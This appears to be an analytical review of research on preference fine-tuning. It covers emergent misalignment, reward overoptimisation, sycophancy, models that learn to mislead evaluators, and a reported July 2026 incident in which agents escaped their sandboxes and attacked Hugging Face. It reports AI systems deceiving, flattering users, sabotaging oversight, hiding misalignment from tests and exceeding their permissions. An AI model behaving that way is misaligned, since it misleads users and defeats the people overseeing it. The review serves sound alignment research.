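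Their disagreement is partly about where to draw the boundary of a problem, but it also helps show where the dispute over fine-tuning lies. Ngo's first point counts against premise 3, while premise 4 concerns whether training makes the AI use what it understands. For example, DeepSeek R1's answer about Chloe's archive depended on the prompt, although the model's abilities did not. Preference-based fine-tuning rests on the assumption that language models resemble the alien who needs only examples.

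### Small datasets and broad changes of character

If fine-tuning selects among what a network already represents, a small dataset on one topic should sometimes change behaviour on many others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that the assistant answered with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of the new model's answers were misaligned, including praise for Nazi ideology and assertions that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. For GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

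The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, such as for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. Code snippets contain no opinions about slavery, so the opinions must come from elsewhere. One explanation is that the network learned in pretraining what kind of character would secretly sabotage someone's program, and fine-tuning made it more likely to answer as that character. The effect also appeared in a base model, so it doesn't require earlier alignment training. But that model's answers were hard to classify because it answered everything in code, and a script that displays "join my cult", for example, is both insecure code and a misaligned answer.

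These models learned by copying examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) came closer to RLHF in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, where they trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers in areas such as health and car maintenance. A single-number reward is too little to describe a villainous persona, but the training still produced broad misalignment. Some of the models mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. The misalignment was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, so the result of reinforcement learning seems to depend on the model's existing tendencies.

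Wang and colleagues also analysed GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They built it using part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They found the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

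*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives further evidence that the structure exists before harmful fine-tuning. Before any such fine-tuning, Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and used the differences in internal activity to define a small set of directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random ones had no effect. Adding them to the original model raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a pretrained model's internal activity on a test question could predict how aligned the answer would be after narrow fine-tuning.

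This evidence favours selection, but there are other explanations. Training on one task may change parts of the network that also control unrelated behaviour, without any inference about who is speaking. The Qwen model had already learned to follow instructions, so its persona directions need not come from pretraining. Removing those directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have failed to learn from the training at all. In Nadaf's own comparison, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and educational code 4.5–8.0%. This does not reproduce the contrast that made implied intent the leading explanation. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle and sensitive to minor properties of the training data.

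*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traced the relevant features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial instructions and responses with the same content did. Perhaps a model trained on text about villains just learns about them, and behaves like one only when the responses it is trained to give are villainous.

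### Why selection cuts both ways

Selection helps preference-based fine-tuning because it lets a small amount of data have a large effect. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model with about 200 harmless examples. A few thousand comparisons might likewise select a decent character, along with everything pretraining taught the network about how decent people behave, including in situations that no judge considered.

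The same mechanism can select a character that nobody intended. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), training a model against its own beliefs can induce misalignment, so judges who reward an error that the model recognises may cause misalignment beyond that error. Ordinary mistakes appear less dangerous than artificial ones. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on incorrect answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the starting model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent. Rewarding a model for cheating on real coding tasks did not produce broad misalignment, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight.

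*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model trained on lists of numbers written by a misaligned model could become misaligned too, even after researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Developers who use AI-written responses in preference pairs therefore can't assume that reading the responses will reveal everything a model learns from them.

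Training may not select a coherent character, either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on harmful data from six areas. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems. A model that has learned the manners and self-description of a good assistant may therefore lack the judgement that ought to go with them.

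The choice between a villain and a decent assistant is also coarse. The five-step argument concerns finer choices, such as whether the customer with the wrong coffee may go to the front of the queue. Rule-followers and people who simulate a bargain can both be decent, but they disagree about this case. Evidence that training can select one broad character over another does not show that it can distinguish between these two kinds of decent person.

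### Whether training rewrites values or redirects them

If fine-tuning only redirects a network, representations from pretraining should survive it and remain usable. The steering experiments fit this idea, since changing one feature restored much of the earlier behaviour. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that preference training may affect only small subnetworks of a model's parameters. But a small change in parameters can have a large effect on what a network computes, so this does not prove that its representation of values is intact.

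A drawback of redirection is that unwanted dispositions can survive too. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the misaligned disposition out of a trained model's parameters, and it remained after all of them. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, earlier work found that harmless fine-tuning can hide misalignment from general tests while leaving it in place for prompts that resemble the original training data. The quick recoveries may also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few aligned examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, largely because the aligned and misaligned examples had responses of different lengths. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

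Fine-tuning also adds something that pretraining did not supply. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject changes a model's internal activity even on the first few words of random text. When the researchers amplified this change, the model wrote text similar to the fine-tuning data. Selecting an existing disposition would not obviously change the model's activity on unrelated text. But most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on narrow, often artificial data, and a varied set of preference comparisons may affect a model differently.

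### Which stage sets expressed values

Bhatia and colleagues tracked the stances in answers from Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through the stages after pretraining. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Fine-tuning on example answers changed these opinions early and sometimes strongly. After training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more often. The share of neutral answers was close to its peak 9% of the way through training. Training on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. The opinions matched the data, since the researchers classed 72% of a sample of relevant WildChat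 entries as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones as supportive. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach opinions about immigration.

The next stage used two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with three training methods: PPO (the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF), DPO, and SimPO (a variant of DPO with no reference model). Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage changed expressed values little, which fits DPO better than PPO or SimPO. On climate change, training on UltraFeedback raised support by one point with DPO, 20 with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

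They attribute the small changes to the data, where the chosen and rejected responses in a pair usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style. To test this, they generated opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answer was always chosen, DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing answer was chosen, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition.

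The formula for the best policy helps explain why starting opinions matter so much. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a one-point reward lead, a position that starts at 50% rises to 88%, but one that starts at 5% rises only to 28%. If the preference data don't distinguish two positions, they give no reason for the positions' relative odds to change.

Larger models show a similar pattern. Google DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual example answers. On tests of misaligned decisions, unsafe responses and cheating, these models scored much like the finished models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The team does not extend the claim to other companies' models.

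These results suggest that something other than preference data determines much of a model's expressed character, but they only partly support the case for pretraining. The Gemini experiment combined pretraining with example answers, and Bhatia and colleagues did not study how pretraining shapes values. Example answers can also pass on the effects of earlier preference training, if the models that wrote them had been trained that way. WildChat's neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. And the opinion a model expresses on immigration may be weak evidence of how it would weigh the interests of two neighbours.

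In a follow-up, Google DeepMind found that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often did not remove the trait.

### What reward models learn

Reward models test premise 4 more directly, because researchers can train different pretrained networks on the same comparisons and see whether they end up with the same values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", more than those built on Meta's Llama, which favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom". The pretrained Gemma and Llama models already differed in the same way.

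The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical settings and data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for the first third of training and then stopped closing. With about 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gap mostly disappeared, but Qwen still differed from the other two. A gap also remained between Llama and Gemma models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group used a method that may preserve more of the original network.

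Pretraining does supply values that the preference data omit, but which values it supplies depends on the pretraining. This supports premise 4, since the same preference data led to different models and nothing in training ensured that either was right. It is also some evidence against the idea that predictive systems converge on one natural abstraction of human values, particularly because the difference between Llama and Gemma chat models mostly grew with model size. Wentworth could answer that both networks may represent human values equally well and differ only in which words they favour by default. One-word answers can't rule this out, nor can they show how either reward model would judge a long reply to a real dilemma.

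A reward model sometimes scores a rejected response above the chosen one, even on pairs it was trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small OpenAssistant reward model, one trained on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF and one not. It defined a feature's imprint as the number of points the feature adds to a response's score when other features stay the same. Training raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, so it taught the model much of what the dataset's creators intended.

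After training, the reward model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of all pairs, a failure that Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. GPT-4 Turbo, which labelled the same responses separately, tended to agree with the reward model. Where GPT-4 Turbo found a difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, it agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it had ranked incorrectly both times. The researchers suggest that the two models share a representation of these qualities.

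If so, resistance might show that the model relies on its own concept of harmlessness, as Wentworth hoped, instead of copying every odd choice by the judges. But the labels may simply be noisy. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference between the responses in 73% of the pairs, and the researchers often couldn't tell them apart either. Two competent models would then agree with each other against a careless annotator, as two competent people would, and their agreement would be little evidence that they shared a deeper understanding of values.

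Different reward models can also share a bias. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared the answers favoured by seven open reward models with American survey responses. Some models matched the public more closely than others, but the order of demographic groups from best to worst matched was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and prompting the models to represent other groups did not correct the bias.

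A shared order might come from similar pretraining text, but similar preference data could produce it too. The measure itself may also contribute, because it turns a model's scores for the answers into a distribution of opinions. A model with nearly equal scores for every answer will look most like whichever group is most divided, but this resemblance would not make it a good representative of that group.

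Wentworth's main worry was that a learner would model the feedback process instead of the values behind it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found signs of this. They trained a billion-parameter reward model on 25 overlapping samples of a dataset, so that each comparison was in 20 samples and missing from five. Their measure of memorisation is

$$\text{memorisation} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{comparison in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{comparison held out}).$$

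If a model gives the chosen response a 95% chance of winning when trained on the pair, and a 30% chance when not, the pair's score is 0.65. The researchers then looked for features of the responses and the judges that predicted these scores.

In PRISM, whose responses came from 21 language models, one of the strongest predictors was which model had written each response. The reward models learned to favour the style of certain models, then had to memorise the cases in which a judge preferred a less favoured one. In the other dataset, Community, the reward models were poor at predicting unseen choices by less educated users. The researchers found no difference in those users' English or topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. The reward models also favoured long, compliant answers in new cases and had to memorise exceptions, such as a judge who preferred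 a one-word reply. Much of what they memorised concerned pairs in which the judge had a strong preference, although a general rule most needs supplementing when the choice is close.

A model's identity and a recruitment round are facts about how someone built the dataset, so these results favour the proxy hypothesis. But they are associations, and some have innocent explanations. People may prefer one language model's style because its answers are better, in which case favouring that style is a reasonable guess. Verhoeven and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a larger model from the same family, but did not test DPO or a frontier-sized network. They recommend evaluating reward models on user groups and language models that were absent from the training data. Accuracy should drop sharply in these tests if a reward model learned patterns specific to the dataset, and only slightly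 if it learned the judges' values.

Removing a known shortcut can introduce new errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data, and describes experiments that weakened the link between length and reward. Overall accuracy fell, and the failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Some of the preference for length was a preference for thorough answers, which the correction also removed.

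## Which failures have been observed

According to premise 5, optimisation and everyday use reach the cases where a model's learned rule departs from people's values. The resulting failures should differ depending on what was missing.

| Gap | Predicted failure | Distinguishing sign | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data leave out facts about the judge or the situation | Averaged-away minorities: the model suits most people and neglects a few with more at stake | The failure disappears when the model receives the missing fact | Train with and without the fact, and compare results for each group |
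| Judges hold false beliefs or can't foresee consequences | Responses that only look good | Approval rises, but correctness or later satisfaction does not | Have judges rate again once they know the facts or the consequences |
| Judges have no settled answer | Frozen snap judgements: the model repeats a passing opinion as a firm one | The model is steadier than the judges, and keeps its answer after they change theirs | Question the same judges later, and after deliberation |
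| The network can't express the best policy | Reversed rankings: DPO favours a worse response | The error depends on which pairs the developer collected | Keep the judges and responses the same, and change how often each pair appears |
| The network learns a feature that often accompanies good answers | Surface proxies, such as length or agreement | The score follows the feature even when quality stays the same | Vary the feature and the quality separately |

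Two of these gaps could produce an assistant that flatters its users. If judges believe the flattery, showing them the facts should help. If the network has learned that good answers usually agree with the user, developers need comparisons in which the better answer disagrees.

In most of the documented failures, models learn to produce responses that only look good, or training rewards surface features in place of what people value. The evidence that training averages away minority preferences or reverses rankings comes mainly from constructed examples and small models. The evidence that training locks in annotators' snap judgements is indirect: annotators contradict themselves, and training turns their choices into fixed scores.

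### When more optimisation makes answers worse

A reward model's score can keep rising after the quality of the responses has started to fall. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgements at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its preferences as correct. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps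 the one with the highest proxy score.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. On the first curve, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve using $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

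Normally distributed random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, choosing responses with high proxy scores selects partly for noise. Each extra proxy point then brings only half a gold point on average, but the gold score never goes down. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that something other than noise causes the fall, such as a feature that stops indicating quality at extreme values.

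The gold model's judgments don't depend on hidden circumstances or false beliefs, and they were consistent throughout this experiment. Overoptimisation therefore doesn't require the faulty judges of premise 2, only a proxy trained on limited data and a search that finds the proxy's mistakes. This supports premises 4 and 5, although larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the results. A larger policy did not overoptimise more.

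Overoptimization also occurs in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured each model's win rate, which was how often GPT-4 preferred its summary to one written by a person. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and the curve Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern well. With weak penalties, the models often performed best after a quarter of the training data. The training loss and the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward had little relation to the win rate, so they gave almost no warning of the decline.

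Recent work shows how slowly additional comparisons help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling could reach. They also proved an upper limit on the improvement in a simplified setting:

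$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Ignoring constants, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, justifies only about twice as much movement away from the starting model. Doubling the data's limit on improvement would require increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a trillion.

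The theory assumes that the quality of one response gives no information about the quality of another. Real reward models generalise, and these were tested on new prompts, but the best scores still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fit that proxy almost as well (0.990), so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The experiment selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

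Developers can collect new judgements as the policy changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeatedly retraining the reward model slowed overoptimisation, though each round helped less than the last. Developers can also combine several reward models, but *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that overoptimisation persists when the models share errors. The method in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* uses disagreement among such models to find comparisons for people to judge. In small experiments with a simulated judge, it increased the share of comparisons that exposed mistakes, but disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every model makes.

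### Agreeing with users who are wrong

Sycophancy is a tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation increases it. Suppose a user has stated a false belief and the starting model agrees with probability $p$. Under the best policy for a given reward and KL penalty, the probability of agreeing changes by

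$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing responses, $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting responses, and $Z$ is the average over all of them.

If the starting model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing response scores half a point more than every correcting one, agreement rises to 40% with $\beta = 0.5$ and to 97% with $\beta = 0.1$. If correcting responses score half a point more, agreement falls to 0.2% with $\beta = 0.1$. Optimisation can therefore turn a small difference in reward into near-total sycophancy or near-total honesty, depending on which responses score higher. Moderate optimisation has little effect on a starting model that almost never agrees because it assigns the facts a probability close to 1.

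Whether weak optimisation pushes a model towards agreement or correction depends on how judges compare agreeing responses with correcting ones. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, agreeing responses get a higher reward on average exactly when the average log-odds of judges choosing them are positive. These log-odds can be negative even when judges choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose judges choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the error is obvious. They choose agreement in 54% of all judgements, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so correcting responses get the higher average reward.

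Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour sycophantic responses. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or an unjustified challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling selected more sycophantic responses on those prompts and less sycophantic ones on the others. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than before training.

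Part of the bias toward agreeing with users comes from the people who judge the responses. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira et al., found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. A judge may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. Shapira et al. suspect the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they did not test this.

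Sycophancy also appears outside trivia. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites experiments in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, and others in which they sided with whichever party to a moral conflict was asking. Those experiments and the open reward models are poor guides to how sycophantic the leading assistants of late 2026 are, because companies now train their models with many other signals and keep their reward models private.

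### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure in a deployed system involved GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

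The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory, and used newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

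Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't detect sycophancy, because sycophancy can make users like the model more.

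The episode shows that such a failure can arise from optimisation, pass a company's checks and reach everyday use. It is less direct evidence about preference-based fine-tuning, because a thumbs-up rates one response and does not compare two. OpenAI also didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The main reward signal had restrained the behaviour, so the failure depended on how much weight the company gave to one kind of feedback.

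### Answers that convince without being correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured whether training a model with RLHF made people worse at spotting its mistakes. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to evaluate the answers and 10 students with programming experience to evaluate the programs. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups evaluated outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

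| Task and reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

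Correctness hardly improved, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. After training, the models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

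In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems in the code that cast doubt on whether these results demonstrate responses that only look good. In the reading task, the reward models were not given the story, and the language model was given such a short extract that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The language model could not learn to answer those questions correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers, so training could only reward how convincing the argument sounded.

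Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but cut the story again, it learned little, but its accuracy did not fall. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the story.

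The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues' finding that people approved more wrong answers still stands for the models they tested. But supplying the information missing from training largely removed the failure, so that gap was probably the cause more than ordinary human weakness. This makes the finding poor evidence that a well-run RLHF pipeline teaches models to mislead.

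*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found, in a different setting, that satisfaction rose and honesty fell after RLHF. More than 80% of an assistant's responses received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, the assistant also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

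### Rating a response after its consequences

A customer can rate a chatbot's shopping advice highly and later regret following it. The rating depends on the customer's prediction of how the purchase will turn out, which the chatbot can influence. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when judges no longer have to predict the outcome.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers who were choosing between three products. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1. For example, if a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none, an honest chatbot scores 0. A chatbot that falsely claims a television has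 8K scores −1 if the customer buys it, though the customer may leave happier.

A large language model played the customers and judges. In standard RLHF, it compared two conversations as soon as they ended. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it was first told what happened afterwards, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, and the chatbots falsely claimed that products had required features. Both satisfaction and real value rose during training with simulated hindsight.

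Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained with DPO on one type of rating or the other. Participants rated the service on a five-point scale right after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
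|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots differed in whether judges saw consequences before rating, so the experiment isolates missing foresight better than a comparison between two unrelated assistants would. The nearly equal immediate ratings show that a developer would learn little by asking customers as they leave. But the simulated outcome revealed the features the product already had, as well as what would happen later. A judge who could read the product list would have caught many of the same lies without a simulation.

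Even with hindsight training, the regret rate was well above zero. In the version that people tested, customers who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they would not find out if a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold over many stages.

They argue that mistakes in the simulator do little harm because the simulator does not read the conversation, so nothing the chatbot says can inflate its forecast. But the chatbot can still influence what the customer buys. If the simulator consistently overrates one brand, training would reward the chatbot for steering customers towards that brand.

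Hindsight also can't settle what people want. The researchers gave every participant a requirement, so there was a correct answer about whether a purchase met it. There may be no such answer for someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice and comes to value different things.

### When the assistant changes the judge

The marketplace chatbot changed customers' beliefs but not their requirements. A model that learns from its own users could change their requirements too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on psychology, economics and sociology to argue that people form preferences partly through interaction, including with the systems meant to satisfy those preferences. For example, people who choose between two options often value the chosen one more afterwards, mostly when their initial preference was weak.

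This would alter the computation that premise 1 describes. Suppose someone who used to welcome criticism of their writing spends months with an assistant that praises every draft. They may then give honest criticism a thumbs-down, and a developer would read that rating as evidence of what they had always wanted. Training on that rating would produce more praise, which would strengthen the person's new taste for it. The model's approval ratings could rise throughout, and the latest users might sincerely endorse the model. The programmer rewired to love iron is an extreme example of the same change.

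Feedback from paid annotators carries less of this risk than feedback from users, because annotators usually judge isolated exchanges and have no continuing relationship with the model. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish the two. They accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in deployed products, but question how often standard RLHF does.

The GPT-4o update shows that ratings can push a model towards pleasing people, but it was available too briefly to show whether it changed their values. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to assistants trained on different feedback, ask about their values before and after several months, then tell them how their assistant was trained and ask whether they endorse any changes. Without random assignment, a change might only reflect which people chose to keep using a flattering assistant.

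### Failures that come from task scores

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their isolated environments, communicated with one another without permission and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* traces the attack to the agents' pursuit of a different kind of target, the evaluation's score.

The attack is, like reward overoptimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, but nothing in that account links it to judgements about which of two responses is better. A program can award points for the wrong thing even when everyone knows exactly what they want. Preference data may have influenced the agents' general dispositions, but showing this would take an experiment that changed the preference data and kept the task training the same.

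One of Wen and colleagues' results is also partly of this kind. Their programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, without a reward model trained on human choices. The researchers chose this reward because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests. It agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other, so it was a reasonable approximation of a hurried judge. Still, the study's largest rise in approval came from training on a task score rather than on learned preferences.

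When a checker rewards a wrong program, developers can fix this by adding tests until the program fails. A reward model that favours agreement, however, may be accurately reproducing the judges' choices. Shapira and colleagues therefore regard sycophancy as a feature of the preferences themselves, one that a more accurate reward model would preserve.

### What good behaviour on ordinary requests shows

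Preference-based fine-tuning often works in cases that no judge has seen. When Chandna and colleagues restored the missing stories, the general reward model helped a language model answer far more questions correctly, even though the reward model had been trained on people's choices between chatbot replies to their own prompts. On most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, sycophancy decreased with more optimisation. Even in the experiments on overoptimisation, quality improved before it declined.

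These results are evidence against the strong form of the pessimistic argument, which holds that a model lacking the judges' full computation must go wrong outside its training data. Nearly every real prompt is new in some respect. If fine-tuned models behaved well only on cases in their training data, users would quickly find them useless, and it would not take careful experiments to expose the failures.

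Good behaviour on ordinary requests is weaker evidence that a model avoids responses that only look good, because such responses would often fool the same people who judge the behaviour to be good. For example, customers gave the marketplace chatbot that left them worse off an average rating of 3.74 out of 5 before they discovered what they had bought.

Testing on ordinary conversations also reveals little about rare cases in which two rules give different answers. If one conversation in 10,000 raises a question like that of the customer with the wrong coffee, a tester who reads 1,000 ordinary conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. The tester would probably find no errors in either a model that follows a stored rule or one that simulates the bargain.
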